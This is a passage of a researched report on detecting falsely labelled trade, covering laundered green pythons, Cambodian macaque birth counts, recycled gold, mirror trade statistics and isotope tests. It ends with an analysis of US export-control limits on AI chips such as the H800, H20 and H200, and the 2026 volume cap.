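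Lyons and Natusch concluded that at least 80 per cent of Indonesia's exported green pythons were wild-caught, a figure news reports often repeat. They extrapolated traders' monthly estimates to at least 5,337 collected snakes a year and compared that total with annual exports, rather than sampling the exports themselves. For the ratio to be 80 per cent or more, exports could not have exceeded about 6,700 a year. But according to Waller and Lichtschein, importing countries reported only about 4,000 a year, fewer than the collectors supposedly caught.

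Either the traders' estimates were too high, or many of the snakes never reached a foreign buyer. Deaths would explain part of the difference. Mongabay's *Snake laundering rampant in the Indonesian reptile export market* (2011) quotes Lyons and Natusch saying they saw hundreds of malnourished, sick or dead snakes. The study is strong evidence of large-scale laundering because the researchers followed snakes to the farms, but it is much weaker evidence for the exact percentage.

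Visits to the farms support the general finding. The conservation biologist Mark Auliya surveyed 11 registered Indonesian reptile facilities in 2006 and found only one that could plausibly have a purpose other than laundering, according to The Independent's *Python in the pet shop*. *Wildlife trade from ASEAN to EU*, by the wildlife trade monitoring group TRAFFIC, draws on visits to every registered facility in the country and reports no sign of breeding in commercial quantities for most species and most companies.

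Before 2001, Indonesia let hunters take 120 of another snake, Boelen's python, from the wild each year. After it stopped setting a wild quota, exporters declared all the Boelen's pythons they shipped as farmed or captive-bred, according to a case study for CITES. Yet zoos and expert keepers had recorded fewer than ten successful breedings in more than 30 years, which suggests that exporters were still selling wild-caught snakes under a new label.

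This laundering is an enforcement failure, but Waller and Lichtschein doubt that more inspections will stop it as long as catching a snake costs less than raising one. They suggest that Indonesia instead change the rule to permit a limited wild harvest, restrict the size of snake that hunters may take, and charge a levy. They think the current harvest does not threaten the species as a whole, because green pythons have a very large range and hunters mostly come across them by chance.

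Biak is the main exception. Adults fell from 37 per cent of the snakes collected there in 2009 to 21 per cent in 2011, which may mean that hunters had depleted the older animals. Legalising the harvest may also fail because hobbyists often prefer captive-bred snakes, which are healthier. Exporters might lose buyers if they had to label wild snakes honestly, so they would still have a reason to lie.

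### Counting births on Cambodian monkey farms

Researchers can detect false captive-bred claims without tracking individual animals if a farm declares more young than its females could have produced. CITES recently applied this check to the long-tailed macaque, a monkey that drug companies use heavily in safety tests. Cambodia exported more than 182,000 long-tailed macaques in 2020–2024, according to UA.News' *CITES reports limited Cambodia progress on macaque exports* (2026).

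In *Implementation of Resolution Conf. 17.7 (Rev. CoP19)* (2025), the CITES Secretariat recommended that all members suspend trade in Cambodian macaques. It found output at five of the country's six registered farms disproportionately high compared with what is biologically possible. According to Mongabay's *CITES secretariat urges suspension of Cambodian long-tailed macaque trade* (2025), the five farms reported three young per female every two years, but births are on average 552 days apart (162 days of pregnancy and 390 days before the next pregnancy).

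In a reply that CITES published, Cambodia said that infants in the wild wean at 420 days, while farms can wean them at 100 to 120 days to increase output. The table compares the two assumptions with the reported births. For early weaning, it assumes that each female conceives again as soon as her infant is weaned.

| Assumption | Days between births | Young per female in two years | Share of reported births left unexplained |
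|---|---|---|---|
| Average interval | 552 | 1.3 | 56% |
| Early weaning | 265–285 | 2.6–2.8 | 8–15% |
| Reported by the farms | 243 | 3.0 | None |

Even if every female conceived immediately and never lost a pregnancy, early weaning would explain most of the excess but not all of it. That is hard to believe of five farms, and the US Fish and Wildlife Service called the rate "impossible on a regular basis". But some females may conceive before weaning ends, and a farm that undercounted its breeding females would report impossible births without having bought any wild monkeys. A capacity check can show that a farm's records are wrong, but it cannot identify which monkeys came from the forest, and any estimate of how many did depends heavily on the assumed interval.

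The check has not settled the case. Mongabay's *CITES rejects proposed suspension of Cambodian monkey exports* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the Standing Committee, which handles compliance between the full conferences, gave Cambodia until November to respond instead of suspending the trade. The assessment that month was far more favorable to Cambodia. *CITES Standing Committee Issues Assessment of Long-Tailed Macaque Monkey Breeding Practices* (2025), a press release from the US National Association for Biomedical Research, presented it as proof that Cambodia complied with international law.

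That reading was too generous. CITES had also issued six recommendations. According to UA.News, the Secretariat reported in October 2026 that Cambodia had not shown that it had fully implemented any of them. When the government was asked for copies of all its export permits, it supplied five. The Secretariat said it could neither confirm nor rule out fraud.

Criminal courts have not resolved the question either. US prosecutors indicted eight people in 2022 over an alleged laundering ring, but a Miami jury acquitted Kry Masphal, a senior Cambodian wildlife official, in March 2024. Cambodia's reported exports fell from 37,920 live macaques in 2022 to 13,305 in 2023. Masphal's arrest and the publicity could have frightened buyers away from honest farms too, so the drop does not show how many monkeys had been laundered.

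The dispute is partly over which macaques count as wild. Cambodia apparently excludes those caught in public places, whereas CITES includes them, so a farm that took monkeys from temples and car parks could sincerely deny taking any from the wild. Even farms that satisfy every inspector may depend on wild capture. CNA's *Indonesia's renewed macaque export push pits research demand against conservation concerns* (2026) describes a new Indonesian farm that plans to export the captive-born, first-generation offspring of 804 wild-caught macaques.

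Better records would make laundering harder. In November 2026 the Standing Committee lifted general trade sanctions on Laos but set conditions for its macaque exports, according to UA.News' *CITES lifts trade sanctions against Laos* (2026). The conditions include annual quotas for each of three farms, reliable identification of each animal and a reconciliation of the farms' records. If officials can match every export to a recorded birth and a numbered mother, a farm cannot add wild monkeys to its stock unnoticed. This works only if one animal's identification is hard to reuse on another. Cambodia relied on numbered collars and gave CITES no information on whether they were destroyed after export, and its microchipping programme has been delayed from 2026 to 2028.

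### Gold that someone has refined before

Recycled gold has a good reputation because it needs no new mining, so responsible-sourcing standards treat it differently from mined gold. The OECD's 2012 due diligence guidance on gold defines recycled gold as previously refined gold that returns to a refiner or similar processor to begin a new life cycle. This includes old jewellery, investment bars and manufacturing scrap. The guidance treats the point of return as the gold's origin, so the refiner need not trace the metal to a mine.

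The LBMA, the trade association for London's bullion market, sets the sourcing rules for refiners whose bars trade there. Its guidance has described recycled gold more loosely than the OECD does, as gold-bearing material that has not come directly from a mine in its first life cycle. On its own, that description might include a crude bangle that a goldsmith cast from newly mined, unrefined gold. The OECD's wording excludes the bangle because nobody has refined its gold. The Responsible Jewellery Council, which certifies jewellery companies, stayed close to the OECD's wording in its 2017 chain-of-custody standard and requires companies to screen their suppliers of recycled metal.

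Newly mined gold can be sold as recycled gold in two ways. A trader may melt it into something that resembles scrap and lie about its source. Or a refinery with lax checks on its sources may refine it and sell the bar, which may later go to a stricter refinery. The second refiner can truthfully call the gold recycled under the OECD's definition because it has already been refined once. Even perfect enforcement of the definition would stop only the first method.

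The OECD's drafters anticipated this problem, and their guidance lists warning signs, including supposedly recycled gold refined in a country through which conflict gold is likely to pass. A refiner who finds a warning sign must investigate further. The definition of recycled gold therefore matters less than it seems to, and much depends on how thoroughly refiners check.

One of the best-known court cases on disguised gold involved a different false label. In 2020 the High Court in London ruled for Amjad Rihan, a former Ernst & Young partner whose team had audited a Dubai refiner. The team had found that the refiner took in gold bars from Morocco that were coated with silver to get around Moroccan limits on gold exports. Auditors could detect the coating by scratching it, but melted gold with a false invoice has no such physical sign.

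*On the trail of African gold*, a study of all 54 African countries by the Swiss development organisation SWISSAID, estimates that traders smuggled at least 435 tonnes of gold out of the continent in 2022. It puts undeclared production by small-scale miners at 321 to 474 tonnes. Most of the smuggled gold goes to the United Arab Emirates, where it acquires legal status on arrival, according to Swissinfo (2024). PBS's *Tens of billions of dollars in gold flows illegally out of Africa* reports that the gap between the Emirates' recorded gold imports from Africa and African countries' recorded exports grew from 234 tonnes in 2020 to 405 tonnes in 2022.

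These totals count all gold that left Africa undeclared, whatever label it carried afterwards. Some of it may have reached refiners as ordinary mined gold with a false country of origin. PBS notes that gold is virtually impossible to trace once a refinery has processed it. The estimates give reason to check recycled labels, because the owners of a large amount of gold would gain from using one, but they do not show how often the labels are false.

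Liberia's figures show how uncertain these calculations are within one country. SWISSAID's *Liberia* (2025) reports that small-scale miners declared 336 kilograms of gold in the fiscal year 2020/21, and estimates that they produced another 4 to 10 tonnes without declaring it, or 12 to 30 times as much. Liberia declared exports of 13.1 tonnes in 2022, but production of only about 5.3 tonnes in 2020/21, including large mines. The industrial mines may have expanded in between. Some exporters may also have shipped undeclared small-scale gold, or gold from neighbouring countries, through official channels. The gap between the two totals does not show how much each of these contributed.

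### Comparing export records with import records

SWISSAID's trade gaps use mirror statistics, a method that compares what one country says it sent with what another says it received. An influential test of the method is Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*. The two economists studied goods moving from Hong Kong to mainland China, where importers paid tariffs and value-added tax at rates that varied widely from product to product. For each product they calculated

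gap = log(exports to China that Hong Kong recorded) − log(imports from Hong Kong that China recorded).

If importers hid goods to save tax, the ratio of recorded exports to recorded imports should be higher for products with higher taxes. Using 1998 data on 1,663 products, Fisman and Wei estimated that each extra percentage point of tax went with a ratio about 3 per cent higher (a slope of 2.93). For a product taxed 10 points more than another, the ratio was therefore about 34 per cent higher, since e^0.293 ≈ 1.34.

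Fisman and Wei also tested whether importers were declaring goods in the wrong category. Misdeclaring a product saves an importer more when similar products carry a low tax, so the gap should shrink as the tax on similar products rises, and it did. When Fisman and Wei repeated the analysis with quantities instead of values, a product's own tax rate had no clear effect on the quantity gap until they accounted for the tax on similar products. The two effects were then about equal and opposite, as one would expect if most of the goods passed through customs but were declared as lower-taxed products.

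Furniture shows how much the incentive matters. In 1996 China taxed closely related kinds of furniture at rates that differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64 per cent higher for the kinds with the highest rate than for those with the lowest. In 1997 the government made the rates uniform, and the difference fell to about 3 per cent. This is an informal comparison within one industry, but it suggests that giving two categories the same duties removes the incentive to pass one off as the other, without extra inspectors. CITES could not treat captive-bred and wild animals alike without giving up the purpose of the captive-bred category, although allowing a legal wild harvest of green pythons would reduce the difference in treatment.

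The size of a trade gap is much less reliable than how it varies. Fisman and Wei's average gap was negative, which taken literally would mean that importers declared more than they bought. This was probably because Chinese customs recorded some goods from elsewhere, such as Taiwan, as coming from Hong Kong when they had only passed through it. The same tax applied wherever the goods came from, so these mistakes should not have been concentrated in highly taxed products and had little effect on the main result. Fisman and Wei also got similar results when they excluded more of the products that mostly passed through Hong Kong, and when they looked at changes in tax rates between 1997 and 1998.

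A gold estimate based on the total gap has no such protection. If an importing country records transit gold under the wrong origin, the estimate includes that error. Records can also disagree for innocent reasons. *China's International Trade of Parrots from 1981 to 2022*, which uses CITES data, mentions trade that the importing country fails to report. A spokesperson for the Emirates' economy ministry said the country could not answer for other governments' export records, according to MyJoyOnline's *Over 30bn worth of gold smuggled from Africa in 2022*. That is fair, but it does not explain why the gap is so large or why it is growing.

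A more basic limitation is that mirror statistics detect a false description only if the trader gives it to one government and not the other. Chinese importers had a reason to misdescribe goods to Chinese customs, while exporters in Hong Kong had no tax reason to do the same. But a wild python exported from Indonesia with a captive-bred permit enters Europe with the same permit, so the export and import records match even though both are wrong. Mined gold labeled as recycled on both sides of the border would also leave no gap between the records.

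### Isotopes, eggshells and parentage tests

A laboratory can test the animal itself instead of its papers. Stable isotopes are atoms of the same element with different masses, and their proportions in an animal's body reflect what it ate and drank. Laboratories report the result as δ = R(sample)/R(standard) − 1, where R is the ratio of heavy to light atoms. If a sample's ratio is 2 per cent lower than the standard's, δ is −0.02, written as −20 per mil. Carbon ratios vary with the kinds of plant at the bottom of the food chain, and nitrogen ratios vary with the animal's place in that chain. An animal raised on farm feed can therefore have different ratios from one that ate a wild diet.

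The period of an animal's life that an isotope test covers depends on the tissue sampled. Prigge, Andersson and colleagues (2024), in *Wildlife trade investigations benefit from multivariate stable isotope analyses*, explain that blood plasma reflects the past days or weeks, while bone reflects months or years. Claws and scales reflect the animal's diet when they grew. A wild snake fed farm mice for a month could therefore appear captive from its plasma but wild from its older tissue.

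Their review finds that isotopes have distinguished captive from wild animals in several species, including geckos and cockatoos, for roughly $7 to $400 per sample. That is an advance on 2015, when Waller and Lichtschein wrote that no technique could do this for green pythons. But isotope ratios vary a lot between places and tissues, and there are few reference databases. Researchers have also done little of the validation a court would want, so an unusual ratio can justify an inspection more easily than a conviction.

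Ordinary genetic tests cannot tell a captive animal from a wild one, because captivity does not change an animal's DNA. But they can check a farm's claim about an animal's parentage. The CITES Secretariat recommended that Cambodia keep records of births, deaths and pedigrees, preferably backed by genetic parentage tests. If the tests rule out all of a farm's adults as parents of a monkey it claims to have bred, the claim is false, unless the parents have died or left and the farm kept no samples from them.

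Lyons and Natusch proposed a cheaper proof for reptiles. They examined 139 eggshells from five python species and suggested that exporters submit one shell for each snake. A farm cannot produce shells without hatching eggs, so the requirement would limit its exports to roughly the number of snakes it hatches. It would not link each shell to a particular snake, and a farm might submit shells from hatchlings that had died.

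Ecuador has authorised no exports of Galápagos iguanas since CITES listed them in 1975, yet other countries have traded them as captive-bred, with Uganda among the main exporters, according to Robin des Bois' *Review of Tuesday December 2 and Wednesday December 3, 2025* (2025). The animals may well have hatched in Uganda, and either isotope or parentage tests could confirm it. But that would not settle the case, because the CITES definition of captive-bred also requires the farm to have acquired its original stock legally. This is hard to reconcile with Ecuador's record unless the ancestors left the islands before 1975. At the 2025 conference, CITES members moved the iguanas to Appendix I, which requires farms that breed them for commercial export to register.

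## Performance limits for exported computers and AI chips

US export rules have long set a performance limit for computers and required a licence for anything faster. They rely on the fact that a laboratory can measure a computer's speed much more easily than it can tell where a python hatched. But a manufacturer can redesign a chip to fall just under the limit, and a buyer can link many slow machines into a fast one. Both can do this without lying, which makes it avoidance rather than evasion.

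### The MTOPS limits of the 1990s

Until the mid-1980s the US government controlled nearly all computers sold to communist countries. This became impractical once manufacturers around the world were making personal computers by the million, so officials focused on the most powerful machines. They rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export any computer rated above a set limit.

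The United States repeatedly raised the performance limit above which computer exports needed a licence. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counts five revisions of the limit between 1993 and August 2000. From January 1996, exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) without a licence to civilian buyers in a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000. In August 2000 the government replaced both limits with a single one of 28,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced another increase, to 190,000, for all but embargoed and sanctioned destinations.

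The civilian limit had risen 27-fold in just under eight years, doubling about every 20 months, roughly as fast as chips were improving. If it had stayed at 7,000, exporters would soon have needed licences for ordinary office equipment.

*Building on the Basics*, a government-commissioned study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) at Stanford, had proposed a way to decide where the limit should be. It argued that limits on computers made sense only if some important military problems required high-performance computers, hostile countries had the expertise to work on those problems, and the computers had features that made them possible to control.

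They derived two bounds from these conditions. The lower bound is the performance of computers that are too small, too numerous or too widely sold for any government to control. A limit below it burdens sellers without denying buyers much. The upper bound is the performance required for the least demanding of the dangerous uses that lie above the lower bound. A limit above it allows the export of machines powerful enough for that use. A workable limit has to lie between the two bounds, so none exists if the lower bound overtakes the upper one.

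In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found a cluster of military research uses starting at about 7,000, and a cluster of operational uses, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. But they expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Computers whose export could not be controlled would then be powerful enough for the research uses within about two years and for the operational uses soon afterwards. Goodman and colleagues therefore wanted the government to review the limit at least once a year.

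The 1996 limit for civilian buyers was at the top of this range, while the limit for military buyers was below the range, at a level of performance the study considered uncontrollable.

The upper bound was the weaker half of the analysis because Goodman and colleagues did not have time to fully review military uses. Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) repeated the three conditions in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. According to GAO, they concluded that neither they nor the US government knew enough to judge which countries could use such computers productively.

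### Clusters of ordinary computers

The MTOPS limits applied to one machine at a time. According to a technical committee that advised the Commerce Department, by May 1999 engineers had linked readily available components into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set the following year. GAO's report includes a photograph of one such cluster at a research centre in India, one of the countries the limit was meant to restrict.

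The controls failed because of how they defined what they covered. Even if honest inspectors had checked every computer leaving the United States, a foreign laboratory could still have bought a roomful of uncontrolled ones and linked them together. GAO concluded that the system was ineffective and found that none of the three replacement measures then under study would solve the problem.

Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that operating a cluster was harder than building one, because without a vendor's software operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. So the limits probably still slowed some buyers down.

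In April 2006, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a new formula called adjusted peak performance.

### October 2022: processing speed and transfer rate

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied performance limits to AI chips. It added entry 3A090 to the Commerce Control List and required a licence to send the chips it covered to China. The bureau would normally refuse the licence.

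A chip had to meet two conditions to fall under the entry. Its processing speed, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a guide from the law firm Arent Fox, gives this figure as the threshold for total transfer in both directions.

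The transfer limit was a sensible response to clustering. Developers train a large AI model by dividing the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. Chips with slow links spend more time waiting, so a cluster of them is less useful than one with the same total speed and faster links.

But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had two that did, the A100 and the faster H100. For China it made versions called the A800 and H800. These matched the originals' computing speed in the number formats that AI developers use, but their links ran at 400 GB/s, down from 600 on the A100 and 900 on the H100. The rule therefore didn't cover the H800, even though its processing speed was more than three times the rule's limit.

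The slower links were a small handicap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that some chips outside the 2022 definition offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. The bureau published no measurements to support this, but it had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek also trained its V3 model on H800s.

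### October 2023: TPP and performance density

The 2023 rule dropped the transfer limit and clarified how to calculate speed. Companies had complained that they could calculate the 2022 figure in several ways, and the bureau agreed. It defined *total processing performance* (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what an AI model requires. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. The speed printed on a chip's data sheet is therefore usually 2 × MacTOPS.

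The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied. Chips can often do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying the speed by the bit length cancels out this difference. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits, and both give a TPP of 4,992. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

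Data sheets often give a second, doubled speed for *sparse* calculations, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. The rule uses the ordinary speed, which for the H100 is about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Its TPP is that figure multiplied by 8, or about 15,832.

A manufacturer could evade a limit on TPP alone by dividing one fast chip into several slower ones, the tactic that had defeated the MTOPS limits. The bureau therefore added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing circuits in square millimetres. The area includes only circuits made with modern, non-planar transistors. A US official quoted by Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, said the measure was meant to stop companies from stringing smaller chips together to get similar performance.

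A chip with a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 900 square millimetres has a density of 6,000 ÷ 900, or about 6.7. If the manufacturer divides it into three equal chips, each has a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres, so the density stays at about 6.7. The rule covers a chip in any of the following cases.

| Part of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
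| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

All three smaller chips fall under a.2. If the manufacturer divided the original chip into four, each would have a TPP of 1,500 and fall outside the entry entirely. The drafters had to set a lower limit somewhere, and connecting chips becomes less practical as they get smaller.

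Under part a of the entry, the bureau would presumptively deny licences to export data-centre chips to China. Exporters could send chips under part b after notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days, if the bureau did not object. The rule also exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", including most gaming hardware. The word "marketed" makes the exemption depend partly on how the seller describes the product, but the TPP ceiling limits what a seller could gain from a misleading description.

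The A800 and H800 now needed licences. The same rule extended the requirement to many other countries and to some overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

### The H20, a chip designed around the 2023 rule

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 at which b.1 begins. Nvidia built it on the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the circuitry disabled. Its density is therefore about 2.9, also below the 3.2 at which b.2 begins. If the silicon had measured less than 740 square millimetres, the rule would have covered the chip at the same speed.

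The H20's computing speed was reduced much more than the H800's. Matching the rated speed of one H100 takes about 6.7 H20s, so replacing a training cluster of 10,000 H100s would take about 67,000 H20s, plus extra power, space and cabling.

But Nvidia didn't reduce the features that the rule left out. The H20's links run at 900 GB/s, as fast as the H100's, and it reads data from memory at 4,000 GB/s, faster than the H100's 3,350. Memory speed matters a great deal for inference. A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory and do roughly two operations with each weight. If the reading takes longer than the calculating, the task is *memory-bound*, and extra computing speed doesn't help.

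A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. It assumes a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), running on a single chip at its rated speeds.

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Time to read all the weights once | 17.5 milliseconds | 20.9 milliseconds |
| Time to calculate one token for one user | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds |
| Most tokens per second for one user | 57 | 48 |

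With one user, the H20 is about 20 per cent faster than the H100, despite having less than a sixth of the H100's TPP. The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read the weights once for all of them but must do the calculations separately for each. In this example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous users and is 6.7 times as fast at about 300.

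Real systems differ from this calculation in both directions. A chip also has to read stored data about each user's conversation, which favours the H20. Processing a long prompt before the answer begins requires a lot of calculation at once, which favours the H100. The H20 is therefore poor for training large models but good for many kinds of inference.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. It notified the company directly and did not change the TPP and density figures in the published entry. In July it said it would grant the licences.

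### The January 2026 rule

On 15 January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy on much faster chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did not change the definition in entry 3A090, so exporters still need a licence. But officials now review applications for China and Macau case by case, instead of starting from a presumption of denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

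The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The table compares them with the earlier chips, using the manufacturers' published specifications. Link speeds are for each chip's main connection to other chips.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | About 2,000 | Not covered | Covered |
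| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Not covered | Not covered |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Covered | Covered |
| MI325X | About 20,900 | About 900 | 6,000 | Covered | Covered |

The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and it is about a quarter below both of the new limits. The MI325X is less than 1 per cent below the TPP limit. The H20 was also just below a limit, 2,400, but it was released after that limit was set. AMD launched the MI325X in 2024, more than a year before the new rule, so the drafters probably chose 21,000 to fit the chip. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and exceeds both limits.

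Including memory bandwidth closes the gap that the H20 exposed in the 2023 definition. The drafters also anticipated that designers might try to avoid the limit by moving memory further from the chip. Any data path between the chip and its memory therefore counts towards the limit unless the exporter has already counted it as interconnect bandwidth, which the application must report separately.

The rule attaches several conditions to case-by-case review:

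- An independent laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications before every shipment. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no stake in the companies involved. It may test a sample from each batch.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the quantity of the same product shipped for use in the United States since its launch, measured in total TPP.
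- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay US orders or divert factory capacity from chips for US customers.
- The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military users, describe the buyer's security and customer checks, and list remote users in China and several other countries.

The laboratory test is a strong check on the chip because the manufacturer's claims are no longer sufficient evidence, but the test does not show how the buyer will use the chip.

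A company probably couldn't design another China-only chip like the H20 to fit under the new limits. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reads the rule as admitting only models already on the US market, not "bespoke designs solely for export". The rule's summary requires a chip to have been commercially available in the United States when the bureau published the rule. The amended regulations don't repeat that condition, but they cap a chip's export volume at half its US shipments, which has much the same effect on a chip made only for China because its cap would be zero. It is less clear whether the rule would exclude a new chip that also sold well in the United States.

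The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, and shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial. Factories in Taiwan make the H200, so it has to enter the United States for testing before it can go to China. On 14 January President Trump imposed a 25 per cent import tariff on chips of this kind, exempting those that stay for uses such as US data centres. In practice the tariff works as a US fee on exports to China.

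### How many chips the volume cap allows

Two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated how much computing power the cap would allow. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) starts from an estimate that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s by the end of 2025, and that AMD had sold MI325Xs with the computing power of another 97,000. It assumes that about 85 per cent of these went to US users. The calculation is

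(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 890,000 H200-equivalents.

CNAS does not expect this total to grow much, because US buyers have switched to newer chips. If officials also approved the H100 and every other newly eligible chip, the total would be 2.3 million.

At 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, 890,000 H200s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three days. No company is likely to put them all in one cluster, but the calculation shows roughly how much computing power the cap allows. CNAS compares the 890,000 chips with the 390,000 H200-equivalents it expects Chinese factories to produce in 2026. The comparison is rough because the production estimate averages two forecasts, one for 300,000 Huawei chips and another for 700,000.

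The 890,000 figure is also the maximum the volume cap allows, not a forecast of sales. CNAS doubts that an exporter could truthfully certify that sales to China would not divert factory capacity. The H200 uses the same manufacturing process as Nvidia's newer chips, and the chief executive of TSMC, which makes the chips, had said that advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. If officials enforced that condition strictly, they might approve very few chips. But CNAS expects the safeguards to be almost entirely unenforceable, and stresses that the administration can change the rule or exceed the cap at any time.

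Chinese policy could reduce sales too. In January 2026 Chinese customs authorities reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. In its paperwork estimate, the US government expected only 100 more licence applications a year.

### Is redesigning a chip to fit the limit a loophole?

One view is that Nvidia complied with the rules as intended. Regulators publish a numerical limit so that manufacturers know what they may sell and can plan around it. An official described the 2023 limits to Export Compliance Daily as a "bright line". On this view, a chip just below the line is no more suspicious than a car travelling just below the speed limit. China gets a weaker product, and US companies keep revenue that might otherwise go to foreign competitors. Commenters on the 2022 rule warned the bureau that Chinese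 products, among others, would replace the US goods it restricted.

Others see these chips as evidence that the rules failed. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2023 that it was adding performance density as a criterion "to prevent technical workarounds". If a rule is meant to stop China from training advanced models with military uses, selling China a chip that trains them nearly as well as a restricted one defeats the purpose of the rule, even if the seller complies fully.

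The evidence supports different answers for different chips. With the A800 and H800, Nvidia used a loophole in the ordinary sense. It reduced a feature that mattered fairly little and kept the one that mattered most, and the bureau then found that the chips were nearly as good for training. The 2022 text allowed these sales, so even perfect enforcement would not have stopped them.

The H20 is harder to judge because the judgment depends on which harm the rule was meant to prevent. The 2023 rule mostly discusses training, and it worked for that purpose, since a buyer needed almost seven H20s to replace one H100. But the rule also mentions China's *deployment* of AI models, which means running them for users (inference), and the H20 is very good at that. Critics who called the chip a loophole were right about inference, but Nvidia could fairly reply that the bureau chose the measures and left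 out memory bandwidth.

The H20 also shows why it matters which feature a limit measures. Reducing TPP makes a chip worse at training, so a manufacturer that redesigns to meet the limit has to give up some of the capability the rule is meant to deny. Lowering the H800's transfer rate took away much less of its usefulness. With the rosewood chair leg, the work needed to escape the controls even brought the wood closer to what the buyer wanted.

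However, limits on individual chips can only make a large training run more expensive, not prevent it, because training depends on the combined performance of thousands of chips. GAO described this cluster problem in 2000, and limiting performance density reduces it but does not remove it. The 2026 volume cap does address the total, but at the level CNAS estimates, it would still allow a great deal of computing power.

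The government raised the MTOPS limits in the 1990s largely because it could no longer control ordinary computers. The case for the 2026 policy is different because the H200 is still controllable. Only a few companies make the chips, and CNAS judges the H200 a significant improvement on anything China can produce itself. In Goodman and colleagues' terms, the government is permitting sales well above the lower bound. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the policy in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, saying that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the US technology industry.

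That argument depends on the United States staying ahead, not on keeping a particular capability out of China. CNAS, which opposes the sales, accepts that the US lead will widen if US computing power keeps growing about threefold each year while exports to China remain fixed. But it expects chipmakers to use the H200 decision to argue for selling the next generation too, so exports may not stay fixed.

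## Foreign subsidiaries, rented computing and other transactions outside an export rule

A chip above the performance limits needs an export licence only if its destination, buyer or use also falls within the rule. Nvidia's B200 exceeds every limit in the 2023 and 2026 rules. Until November 2026, a US supplier could send it to a Malaysian company without a licence, although sending it to Shanghai required one. A Chinese company could therefore use a B200's computing power without a licence if the rules let it buy the chip through a unit abroad or rent time in someone else's data centre.

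### Where the buyer has its headquarters

An export rule can identify a Chinese buyer by its address, by where it or its parent is headquartered, or by its owners. The address is the easiest to check but also the easiest to change, because registering a company in another country costs almost nothing compared with a shipment of AI chips.

From 17 November 2023, a new Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule required exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the aim was to stop firms in these countries from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches.

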